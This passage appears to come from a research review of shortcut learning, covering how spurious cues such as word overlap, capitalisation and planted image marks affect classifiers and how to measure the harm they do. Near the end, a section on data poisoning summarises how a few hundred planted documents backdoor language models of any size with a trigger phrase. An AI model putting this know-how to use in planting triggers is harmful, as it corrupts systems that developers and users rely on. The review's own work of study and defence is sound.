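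UNMASK compares each edited text only with the original. Comparing it with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text would also help, especially for the overlap patterns. Removing overlap means rewording much of a sentence, while removing "never" may mean changing only one or two words. Yang and colleagues found that on one question, a model changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and in 14% when it altered 60%. The overlap patterns may therefore have the largest effects partly because they need the largest edits. The tiny changes in the sentiment control suggest that editing alone has little effect on that task, but inference depends on the exact relation between two sentences and may be more sensitive to edits.

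Cues that occur together cause another problem. When an input contains several of the known patterns, GPT-4o removes them all at once, and the change in probability counts towards each pattern whose removal the code confirms. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the figure is therefore an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. In their tests on toxic comments, removing interjections along with other cues lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24.3 points. When the edit removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant. (The figure isn't a strict upper limit, since an incomplete removal like the one with "cannot" makes it too low.)

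Removing one cue at a time can hide that cue's effect. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives the example of deleting a person's race but leaving their name, from which the model may infer the race and answer as before. Replacing the cue with a different value reduces this problem, because the model can use the new value instead of inferring the old one. This kind of replacement is easy for names but hard for negation.

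*LIBERTy* (2026) objects more broadly that language models edit text using heuristic assumptions and do not reproduce the process that generated it. A reviewer who had disliked a film would have written a different review, not the same one with a few words changed. This objection matters more for predicting what happens when the world changes than for testing whether a classifier reacts to a particular word.

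Finally, the edit may change the correct answer. A reviewer checked 100 of the edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 kept the original label (49 of 50 on toxic comments and 45 of 50 on inference). The edits in the other five inference pairs narrowed or softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", and the paper describes these as borderline.

Even a few such edits can distort the results. Suppose a perfect classifier gives every correct label a probability of 100%, and 10% of the edits change the label. On those edits, its probability for the old label falls to zero, so the average falls by 10 points. That drop is well past the three-point threshold and larger than most of the published changes for contradiction patterns, although this classifier has no shortcut. Bad edits make small effects hard to trust, but they probably don't explain most of the BERT results,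 because RoBERTa's predictions changed much less on several of the same edits. Checking more edits by hand for each pattern would help, since the audit covered only five per pattern.

Stricter automatic checks reduce the number of bad edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model can mark an edit as infeasible, a second model judges each rewrite, and a third gets one attempt to correct a failed rewrite before the system discards it. But the remaining inputs are those in which the trigger was easy to remove without changing the answer, and the model being tested may treat them differently from the rest. A study should therefore report how many inputs it discarded for each pattern, along with the effect of the edits on those that remained.

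## Do broader or more frequent patterns do more harm on new data?

When a cue becomes more common in the training data, the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on data where the cue is absent or misleading. But the more common of two cues doesn't necessarily do more harm, because models learn some cues much more readily than others. There is also too little published data to show whether the patterns with the highest generality or coverage in a single model cause the most errors.

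### Raising the prevalence of one cue

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, on film review sentences from SST-2. Singh planted a cue by putting negative reviews in capitals and positive reviews in lower case, and varied the share of training reviews with the cue. Singh then tested the models on two versions of the reviews, one with the cue in every review and one with the original, "clean" text.

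With no planted cue, Llama classified 93.2% of the clean reviews correctly. At a prevalence of 99%, it classified 49.0% correctly, no better than guessing. Gemma fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The table shows the gap between accuracy with the cue and accuracy on clean text. The second column assumes that these runs used 2,000 training reviews, the number the paper gives for its main SST-2 experiments.

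| Prevalence of the cue | Clean reviews among 2,000 | Gap for Llama (points) | Gap for Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| 95% | 100 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| 99% | 20 | 51 | 39 |

The harm rises with prevalence, but not in proportion. Raising prevalence from 90% to 95% adds only a few points to the gap, while raising it from 95% to 99% more than doubles the gap. The second increase removes four fifths of the remaining clean reviews, which are the only ones from which the model could learn to do without the cue.

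Singh also trained both models on 10,000 reviews at 99% prevalence, which leaves 100 clean reviews instead of 20. Llama's accuracy on clean text rose from 49.0% to 69.6%, but Gemma's barely changed, at 61.2%. The number of clean examples may matter as well as their share, though two models are not enough to say how much.

Singh also tested a more natural cue, word overlap in MNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. A pair fits the shortcut if it has high overlap and is an entailment, or has low overlap and is not an entailment. When 99% of the training pairs fitted, Llama scored 95.8% on pairs that fit the shortcut and 81.1% on a balanced set. When none fitted, it scored 17.1 points lower on the fitting pairs than on the balanced set. Singh attributes this to the balanced set being easier. But this cue is neutral when 50% of the training pairs fit. At 0%, every training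 pair goes against the rule, so a simpler explanation is that the model learns the reverse rule.

More frequent patterns also did more harm in image experiments, which had more repeated runs. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The digit matched the class in either 15/16 or 127/128 of the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. They used four types of network and ran each experiment five times. They also planted background and gender cues in two other image datasets. The higher prevalence raised the error rate in all 16 comparisons, by at least 2.1 percentage points, with standard errors of at most 0.8 points.

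### Why the last few percent matter so much

One explanation is that a model can memorise the exceptions if there are few enough of them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) considers a large model that fits its training data perfectly, so if it relies on the cue, it must memorise every example where the cue predicts the wrong label. The paper hypothesises that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. At 99% prevalence, relying on the cue leaves very little to memorise.

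Singh's results contain a sign of this. In one procedure, Singh trained Llama on the 10,000 reviews with 99% capitalisation. After training, it misclassified only seven of those reviews, so it must have classified at least 93 of the 100 clean ones correctly. But models trained on the same data classified only about 70% of clean test reviews correctly. Llama had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning to classify clean reviews in general.

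Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn a similar idea into a calculation. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. If a rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe and costs an average of $D(p)$ extra bits per example, the total for $N$ examples is

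$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

A shortcut is cheap to describe but needs more corrections. The robust rule becomes the shorter description only when the number of examples exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{L(\text{robust})-L(\text{shortcut})}{D(\text{shortcut})-D(\text{robust})}.$$

Suppose the robust rule is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. With two labels, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time needs 0.469 bits per example to correct its errors, so the robust rule gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. That threshold rises to about 3,500 examples if the shortcut is right 95% of the time, and to about 12,400 at 99%.

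In this theory, more data doesn't always help. If a complicated cue predicts the training labels better than the robust rule, a model with enough data will eventually switch to that cue and fail when the data source changes. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a range of dataset sizes in which models use the robust rule. They tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colors and watermarks, and report that networks switched between cues in the predicted order.

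### Which inputs go wrong first

When a cue is common in one class's training examples, a model can make two kinds of error. It may assign that class to other inputs that contain the cue, or miss members of the class that lack it. Bacha and George (2025) measured both in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a colored square to some of the dog pictures in a CIFAR-10 training set of dogs, ships and automobiles, then trained a small network on it. They did this for 17 shares of marked dog pictures between 0% and 100%.

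As the share of training dogs with the square rose, the network soon began to label ships with the square as dogs, but it continued to recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. Bacha and George point out that no ship in the training data had the square, so the network could not learn from that data that a ship could have one. The training data did include dogs without the square until the share reached 100%.

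Generality reflects only the first kind of error. The score for the pattern square → dog would rise if the network labeled more ships containing the square as dogs. Mistakes on dogs without the square can't affect the score, because those images don't contain the trigger.

Besides capitalisation, Singh tested a speaker prefix as a cue, adding "Speaker 1:" to positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" to negative ones. The clean test reviews have no prefix, so the errors on them come from the cue's absence. The generality of "Speaker 1:" → positive is undefined there because no inputs match. A developer who expects a cue to disappear therefore needs to test on inputs without it, whatever the pattern's generality.

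### Different cues at the same prevalence

At 99% prevalence, Gemma classified 84.2% of clean reviews correctly after training with the speaker prefix, but 60.2% after training with capitalisation. For Llama, the gap between the two tests was about 30 points with the prefix and 51 with capitalisation. The two cues were equally frequent and reliable in the training data, so neither frequency nor reliability can explain the difference.

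Part of the difference between the capitalisation and prefix results may come from the test. The usual release of SST-2 is entirely in lower case, which was the sign of a positive review in the capitalisation experiment. If Singh used that version, a model that relied only on letter case would call every clean review positive and be right about half the time, which fits Llama's 49.0%. The cue would point to the wrong label on clean negative reviews, whereas clean reviews in the prefix experiment would have no cue. A fairer comparison would attach each cue to reviews with the opposite label.

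Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid this problem by keeping the cue and the test the same and changing only how visible the digit is. The strong version blends the digit into the picture at 75% and the weak version at 25%. The table shows how many percentage points of error each version added compared with training on random digits.

| Network | Weak, 15/16 | Weak, 127/128 | Strong, 15/16 | Strong, 127/128 |
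|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 21.0 |
| VGG-11 | 10.2 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 45.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.7 |

At equal prevalence, the stronger digit added 1.9 to 3.1 times as many errors as the weaker one. In this experiment, making the digit more visible increased errors about as much as making exceptions eight times rarer. For ResNet-18, the weak digit at the higher prevalence and the strong digit at the lower one both raised error by 7.2 points, although a ranking by prevalence alone would put the first well above the second.

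The choice of network matters just as much. The strong digit at the higher prevalence added 9.7 points of error for ConvNeXt-T and 45.2 points for VGG-11, even though both were trained on the same skewed images.

### How easily a model can extract a cue

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that help determine whether a model uses a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the training label, and availability is how easily the model can extract the cue from the input. In the digit experiment, prevalence changes predictivity and blending strength changes availability.

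To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data with two hidden features, each a number whose sign points to one of two labels. The core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut feature was right less often. They then made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. They measured the result as

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

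Reliance here measures how much more closely the answers follow the shortcut than the core feature. The formula subtracts the best possible classifier's reliance because using the shortcut a little can be sensible when it carries real information.

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often. For example, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong as the core feature produced a clear bias. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while purely linear models had little or none. The effect also appeared in images where the features were the colors of a circle and a square. An image network relied too heavily on the circle's color when the circle was larger, even if the square's color was more reliable.

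The distinction is less clear outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in trained networks and finds that it rises with the correlation between the cue and the correct label. (NTK, the neural tangent kernel, approximates how a wide network learns.) A cue may therefore look easy to extract partly because it was a good predictor during training. The paper also warns that its measure can miss a shortcut if the model learns another one sooner.

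Researchers can estimate availability in language models too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measures how compactly a small classifier can encode whether a feature is present, given GPT-2's internal representation. A shorter description means the feature is easier to extract. In one sentiment set-up, the description length was 171 for the spurious cue and 907 for the intended feature. In another, the figures were 897 and 159. The ratio of the spurious cue's length to the intended feature's ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. Fine-tuning favored whichever feature was easier to extract.

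Coverage and odds ratios computed from the training data would be identical for the strong and weak digits. A score based on the trained model's answers, such as generality, could distinguish them, provided the test set includes pictures in which the digit indicates the wrong class. This is a reason to score the model's answers as well as the training data.

### Does alignment inside the model explain the difference?

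Singh proposes a different explanation for why capitalisation did more harm than the speaker prefix. The proposal uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from a model's internal representation of the text. A probe's coefficients define a direction, and moving along it makes the property more likely according to the probe. Singh fitted one probe for sentiment and one for the cue at every layer, and compared their directions:

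$$\text{alignment}=|\cos(w_c,w_s)|=\frac{|w_c\cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|},$$

where $w_c$ contains the coefficients of the sentiment probe and $w_s$ those of the cue probe. Alignment is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. The paper calls it Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement.

The idea is that a model can represent a cue without the cue affecting its answers. Changing the cue shifts the sentiment reading if the cue's direction overlaps with the sentiment direction, but not if the two are perpendicular. In the prefix experiment, the probes could identify the speaker almost perfectly, so the model clearly represented the cue. But the final alignment between the two directions in the runs with 10,000 reviews was only about 0.01 for both models, compared with 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma for capitalisation.

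However, higher alignment doesn't consistently mean more harm. In the plots of training at 99% prevalence, Gemma's alignment for capitalisation was 0.31 to 0.34 and Llama's was 0.26 to 0.28, yet Llama had the larger gap. Llama's alignment was roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both the speaker prefix and word overlap, but the gap was about 30 points for the prefix and 15 for overlap.

Singh also tried to reduce the harm by penalising alignment during training. Accuracy on clean or balanced data improved for capitalisation and word overlap but not for the prefix. This would be good evidence that alignment matters, but all four improvements (two cues in two models) are exactly 10.0 points, and both changes for the prefix are exactly −0.2 points. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

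The other evidence is also limited. Both models have only about a billion parameters, and two of the three cues are artificial. The SST-2 probes learned from at most 100 examples, although each direction has more than a thousand coefficients. The published numbers come from one random seed. An appendix plots results for three more seeds, labeled "illustrative", but doesn't list their numbers separately. For now, alignment is a plausible reason to investigate a cue, but it can't replace counting the model's errors.

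### The same cue in different models

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, compared two ways of classifying text. A discriminative classifier, here BERT, learns to predict the label from the text. A generative classifier, here GPT-2, learns how likely the text is under each label and chooses the label that makes it most likely. The researchers rewrote SST-2 reviews in internet slang or imitation Shakespeare, and varied how often slang went with positive reviews and Shakespeare with negative ones, from 50% to 90% of the time. In the test reviews, they assigned the styles at random.

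GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every level, and the gap widened as the style became a better predictor of the label. At 90%, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was close to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. The suggested reason is that a generative classifier has to account for everything in the text, including its style, while a discriminative one can ignore whatever doesn't help it choose between labels. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* comes to the opposite conclusion, but Kasa and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from images.

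The paper reports overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from the test with random styles, because the four combinations of style and sentiment are about equally common there, and a model that fails completely on one of them can't score above about 75%. A test set with the same 90/10 mix as the training data would explain the figure, since only 10% of its reviews would have a style that conflicts with their sentiment. This doesn't undermine the comparison of the worst groups, but the overall figure isn't evidence of good performance on new data.

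BERT and GPT-2 also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, and the text experiments used one random seed. Stronger evidence comes from two small networks that Kasa and colleagues trained in the same way on artificial data. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters and the generative one had 18,440. The generative network again did worse when the misleading cue agreed with the label 90% of the time.

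A model can have low worst-group accuracy without using a shortcut. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the smallest generative model scored zero on its worst group, with an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833. A program that called every comment non-toxic would get the same three scores if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic. Such a program ignores every cue, yet any pattern ending in "non-toxic" would have a generality of 100%. The program's base rate of "non-toxic" predictions would also be 100%, and comparing the two would show that the high generality doesn't come from a cue.

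*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a cue as harmful for a given model if it makes the task easier for that model, so the same cue may be harmless for another. The paper measures difficulty by how many layers a network needs to classify the training inputs. A cue makes the task easier if the network would need more layers once the cue no longer correlated with the label. This definition could identify a risky cue before anyone collects new data, but it describes how a network solves the task and doesn't count the resulting errors.

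### Do the scores rank patterns in one model?

Developers who have a list of a trained model's patterns need to know which ones to fix first. Two published tables give several scores for each pattern and a measure of its effect, so we can check whether the scores put the patterns in the right order. We calculated the correlations below ourselves, as neither paper reports them.

We use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. If $d_i$ is the difference between pattern $i$'s positions in the two orderings, and there are $n$ patterns without ties, it equals

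$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean no clear relation. We gave tied items their average rank and used the version of the formula that allows for ties.

The first table lists the ten MNLI patterns from Ravuru and Srivastava, who measured each pattern's causal effect by editing its trigger out of the text. We compared the size of that effect with three properties of the training data.

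| Property of the pattern | All ten patterns | Without the three word-overlap patterns | Six contradiction patterns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage within the label | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Odds ratio | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.37 |
| Share of matches that have the label | −0.56 | −0.04 | 0.37 |

The first column seems to favor coverage partly because of the three word-overlap patterns, which are versions of the same cue and have both high coverage and the three largest effects. Without them, the correlation for coverage falls to 0.32. Among the contradiction patterns, it is close to zero, and the correlations for the other two properties change from negative to positive.

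Ravuru and Srivastava's ten patterns stay in the same order if we count coverage over all inputs. We can convert their figures because they used equal numbers of each label.

The last row is the closest measure to generality in this table, because it is also a share of the inputs that contain the trigger. But it uses the correct labels in the training data, while generality uses the model's answers on new data, so its correlation of −0.56 is weak evidence about generality. The causal effect is a change in the model's probability for a label and doesn't count errors, so it isn't a measure of harm.

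Sentiment words are another reason not to rank patterns by how strongly they predict the label. In Ravuru and Srivastava's film review experiments, the sentiment-word patterns had average odds ratios of about 5, compared with about 3 for word overlap in MNLI. Yet editing out the sentiment words barely changed the model's output, while editing out word overlap had the largest effects. Retraining the model to rely less on sentiment words also barely changed its accuracy on full film reviews, which went from 92.1% to between 91.9% and 92.0%.

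The second table, which has the eight patterns that Haraguchi and colleagues published in 2023, is the only one of the two that contains generality itself. We compared generality with the size of the drop in F1.

| Patterns included | Rank correlation of generality with the F1 drop |
|---|---|
| All eight, as published | 0.18 |
| All eight, with the probable misprint for "not" corrected to −22.2 | 0.35 |
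| Seven, without "not" | 0.77 |
| The four inference patterns | −0.20 |
| The four sentiment patterns | 0.32 |

One row changes the result from almost no relation to a strong one. Even the correlation of 0.77 is misleading, because it mixes two tasks and two models. The sentiment patterns all have higher generality than the inference patterns, and most of them also have larger F1 drops. These differences between tasks could come from the star ratings or the way F1 was averaged, and they don't help a developer compare two patterns in the same model. Each task has only four patterns, which is too few to show whether generality and F1 drop are related within it.

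### Why these correlations settle very little

With ten patterns, a correlation of 0.72 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.93, even if we treat the patterns as a random sample. With seven patterns, the interval around a correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the true relation could be strong, absent or negative.

The patterns are also not a random sample, because Haraguchi and colleagues published only patterns that passed their cut-offs and chose examples with large values. Leaving out the weak patterns can hide a real relation between generality and harm or create a false one. Suppose the two are unrelated, but a pattern is published if either is very high. Patterns with low generality will then appear in the table only if they do a lot of harm, while those with high generality may do little. The published patterns would show a negative correlation that is absent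 from the full list.

The F1 drop is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it includes errors unrelated to the trigger and depends on the mix of labels. There is little reason to expect harm to be closely related to generality anyway, since the error rate also depends on the true label rate.

A proper test would include every pattern found by a search in one model, even those that look harmless. It would compute generality on one part of the new data, then use the other part to count how many errors disappear when the trigger is edited out without changing the correct answer. About 100 distinct patterns would narrow the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 to 0.11–0.47. The test should also compare generality with simpler scores, such as the number of matching inputs or the excess over the base rate.

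We found no study that tests whether more general patterns do more harm across a large, unselected set of patterns, although our search was brief and may have missed one. The closest was *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), which reports that most words with a chance link to a label influence a model's predictions. But a word can influence many predictions without making them wrong.

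## When does the test data give the wrong picture of severity?

Haraguchi and colleagues scored each pattern on a single new dataset. The same pattern in the same model could score differently on another dataset, because generality and coverage both depend on which inputs the dataset contains. A dataset can also hide harm. It may contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, so that following the cue still gives the right answer. Or the cue may be so rare that a test finds no errors, even though the model will make thousands once it is in use.

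### One model scored on three datasets

Suppose a model answers "contradiction" on 95% of the true contradictions that contain "never" and on 60% of the other pairs that contain it. We assume these two rates hold on three invented datasets and the model makes no other kind of error. The datasets differ only in the true label rate, which here is the share of pairs containing "never" that are true contradictions.

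| Among pairs with "never" | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label rate | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Generality | 91.5% | 74% | 63.5% |
| Error rate | 10.5% | 38% | 54.5% |

Generality is highest on the dataset where the pattern does the least harm. In the earlier formula for generality, $g=qt+(1-q)r$, $q$ is the true label rate, $t$ is 95% here and $r$ is 60%. The error rate is

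$$\varepsilon=q(1-t)+(1-q)r.$$

As $q$ rises, generality rises if $t > r$, and the error rate falls if $r > 1-t$. Both conditions hold for any model that is good at spotting true contradictions and overuses the cue.

With Dataset A, the rest of the 2023 method could also miss the pattern. If the model is also wrong on about 10% of the other pairs, its accuracy is no lower than usual when "never" is present. The method looks for a drop in F1, so it might not count the pattern as a shortcut, although the lopsided mix of labels could still lower F1.

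### Do new datasets expose known shortcuts?

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested how well accuracy on new data reflects reliance on shortcuts. They used question answering, in which a model answers a question by copying text from a passage. Their ten models were all trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets that earlier researchers had used as out-of-distribution tests.

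They also ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with the first person named in the passage, or choosing the text closest to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it would answer correctly and those it would not. They measured reliance as the model's relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

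The table compares the two kinds of ranking using Kendall's rank correlation. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the correlation is roughly the difference between the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by 45. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Štefánik and colleagues trained one type of model on each dataset and measured its average reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

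| Dataset | Rank agreement with low shortcut reliance | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(The paper also prints 0.87 for TriviaQA in a second table, but its published scores for each model give 0.81.)

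Two of the five new datasets were much worse guides to shortcut reliance than the ordinary SQuAD test. On NaturalQuestions, 24 pairs of models were in the same order as their shortcut reliance and 20 were in the opposite order, which is little better than chance. On TriviaQA, 40 pairs were in the same order and 4 in the opposite order, compared with 37 and 6 on SQuAD. With only ten models, that small advantage could be due to chance.

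Even the good datasets are better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. The four models that relied least on shortcuts are all large and are the four most accurate on TriviaQA. But a version of T5 ranks first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, even though its average reliance on shortcuts was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model.

The training experiment suggests that the datasets share shortcuts, because a model trained on any of them relied to some extent on the shortcuts that work in SQuAD. Even the model trained on AdversarialQA relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts tested, and the one trained on NewsQA relied significantly on four. The much larger figures for TriviaQA and SearchQA may be somewhat inflated, because a model trained on another dataset is probably less accurate on SQuAD, which makes the same drop in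 points a larger relative drop.

Shared shortcuts don't explain the whole table, though. Training on TriviaQA produced one of the strongest reliances on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was still the best dataset for exposing reliance in other models. NaturalQuestions was the worst, even though training on it produced no more reliance than training on SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format is partly responsible, because SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those of NaturalQuestions contain references within the text. Accuracy on such data may mostly measure how well a model handles the format. A dataset can therefore be a poor test for shortcuts even if the shortcuts fail on it.

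### How different was ANLI?

This matters for the inference results of Haraguchi and colleagues, who took their new data from the training part of ANLI. People wrote ANLI's pairs to try to fool a model, but most of the pairs in the training part didn't fool it, so the usual cues may still work on them.

In the third round, Nie and colleagues gave a passage and a label to each writer, who tried up to ten hypotheses until the model got one wrong. The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and whose labels other people confirmed. The training set also includes the pairs that did not fool the model, and nobody checked the labels of those pairs. The model disagreed with the writer on only 17.47% of the pairs in that round, so it must have given the intended answer on roughly 85% or more of the training pairs.

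The two parts are very different tests. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and the older SNLI dataset correctly labeled 22.1% of the third round's test pairs, below the 33% expected from guessing. The RoBERTa model that Haraguchi and colleagues used scored an F1 of 77.8 on the training pairs.

ANLI's training set also seems to share some of MNLI's cues. Nie and colleagues trained a model on ANLI's hypotheses alone, and it predicted the labels of MNLI pairs from their hypotheses with 52% to 55% accuracy. It could only beat chance by using cues in the wording that work in both datasets. This overlap is not surprising, because the writers for both datasets worked from similar instructions, such as to write something "definitely incorrect". Nie and colleagues mention negation in contradictions as a likely example of such a cue.

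In the reverse experiment, a model trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI was right on 32.2% of the third round's test pairs, about the same as guessing. So the cues from the older datasets carry over at least partly to ANLI's training data, but apparently not to the test pairs.

The F1 drop for the pattern linking "never" to contradiction may therefore be smaller than it would be on data where the word doesn't help predict the label. A pattern whose cue works equally well in MNLI and in ANLI's training set might not appear in the results.

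Switching to the test part wouldn't solve the problem. If "never" is as common there as in the training part, only about 18 of the 1,200 test pairs contain it. Even the development and test parts of all three rounds together would have only about 96 matches, just under the minimum of 100. These pairs also overstate harm, since they are in the dataset because a similar model got them wrong. It would be better to take hypotheses from text that nobody wrote to fit a label, though someone would then have to label the pairs.

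### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer with several datasets can check whether a cue depends on any one of them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, many of which contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset.

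When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier's AUC was 0.996. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one held out, the AUC fell to 0.912. On one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was 94.5% if the classifier had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% if it had not.

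To find out which cues depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the classifier's coefficients before and after leaving each dataset out. A coefficient $w_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ pushes the prediction towards "malicious". If $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the coefficient after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 after training on all the data, and 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 after leaving out each of three datasets in turn. Its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, so nearly all of its influence came from the third dataset. Fomin treats features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Among the 50 strongest features, this cut-off flagged 28% with one language model and 44% with another. The exact share means little, because the 28% would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

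Fomin measured retention and caught features that a simple count would have missed. Six of the 14 flagged features in the first model were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like good evidence. One such feature kept only 3% of its coefficient when Fomin left out a particular dataset.

But removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests. Redundancy can also distort retention. If two features carry the same information, retraining may shift weight from one to the other, making the first look as if it depended on the missing dataset.

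Researchers could apply the same test to input-output patterns by retraining the model with one dataset left out at a time and measuring how much the effect of inserting the trigger changes. This takes little compute for the simple classifiers in Fomin's study, which train in minutes, but much more for a large model.

This method, like Wang and colleagues' comparison of two datasets, cannot expose a cue that works in every dataset tested, because the cue's retention would be close to 1. Fomin acknowledges that the method understates the problem when the datasets share a methodology. For example, the word "never" would probably have high retention across SNLI, MNLI and ANLI.

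### How few examples can teach a cue?

The second way to miss harm is to test on data in which the cue hardly ever appears. This matters partly because models sometimes learn rare cues from a handful of examples.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern, such as a small square in the corner or a layer of random noise, to a few training images from one class. They used three standard image datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the network's predicted probability for that class by more than ten percentage points.

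With the strongest noise pattern, three marked images were enough to raise this count significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class, and in some cases one image was enough. Smaller patterns were generally harder for the networks to learn.

An ordinary test would not reveal any of this. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unmarked test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, whether the training data had no marked images or a thousand. Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from the other classes, but the strong noise also lowered the accuracy of networks that had never seen it in training. Accuracy dropped further only once the training data included about 10 to 100 marked images. One to three marked images can therefore teach a network an association that shifts its probabilities, but changing many of its answers takes more images.

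So few examples probably suffice because the pattern, though rare, always appears with the same label, so relying on it never causes an error in training. Yang and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical version of the task. They found that if the pattern is strong compared with the noise around it, its effect grows sharply as soon as the share of marked examples rises above zero. In the experiments with a common cue, by contrast, the harm depended on how many exceptions remained.

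Natural cues can have the same effect, although less reliably. Yang and colleagues used photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn scenery or water. They removed all photographs of one setting from the training data, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs made the network significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind.

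Generality works poorly for finding cues like these because a minimum-count filter discards any pattern with few or no matches. Adding the cue to the test inputs might produce a very high score, but somebody would have to suspect the cue first.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is a deliberate version of the same problem. An attacker plants documents in the training data so that the model later misbehaves when a certain phrase appears. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

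Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. A few hundred were enough to poison language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour only slowly.

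The prevalence of a planted cue is therefore a poor guide to its effect. The same documents work about as well in a larger training set, even though they make up a smaller share of it. A planted pattern can have very high generality and zero coverage in any dataset that the attacker didn't write. It does no harm on ordinary inputs, so it is severe only in the third sense, after a shift in the data, which the attacker can cause by using the phrase.

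### From a clean test to a million uses

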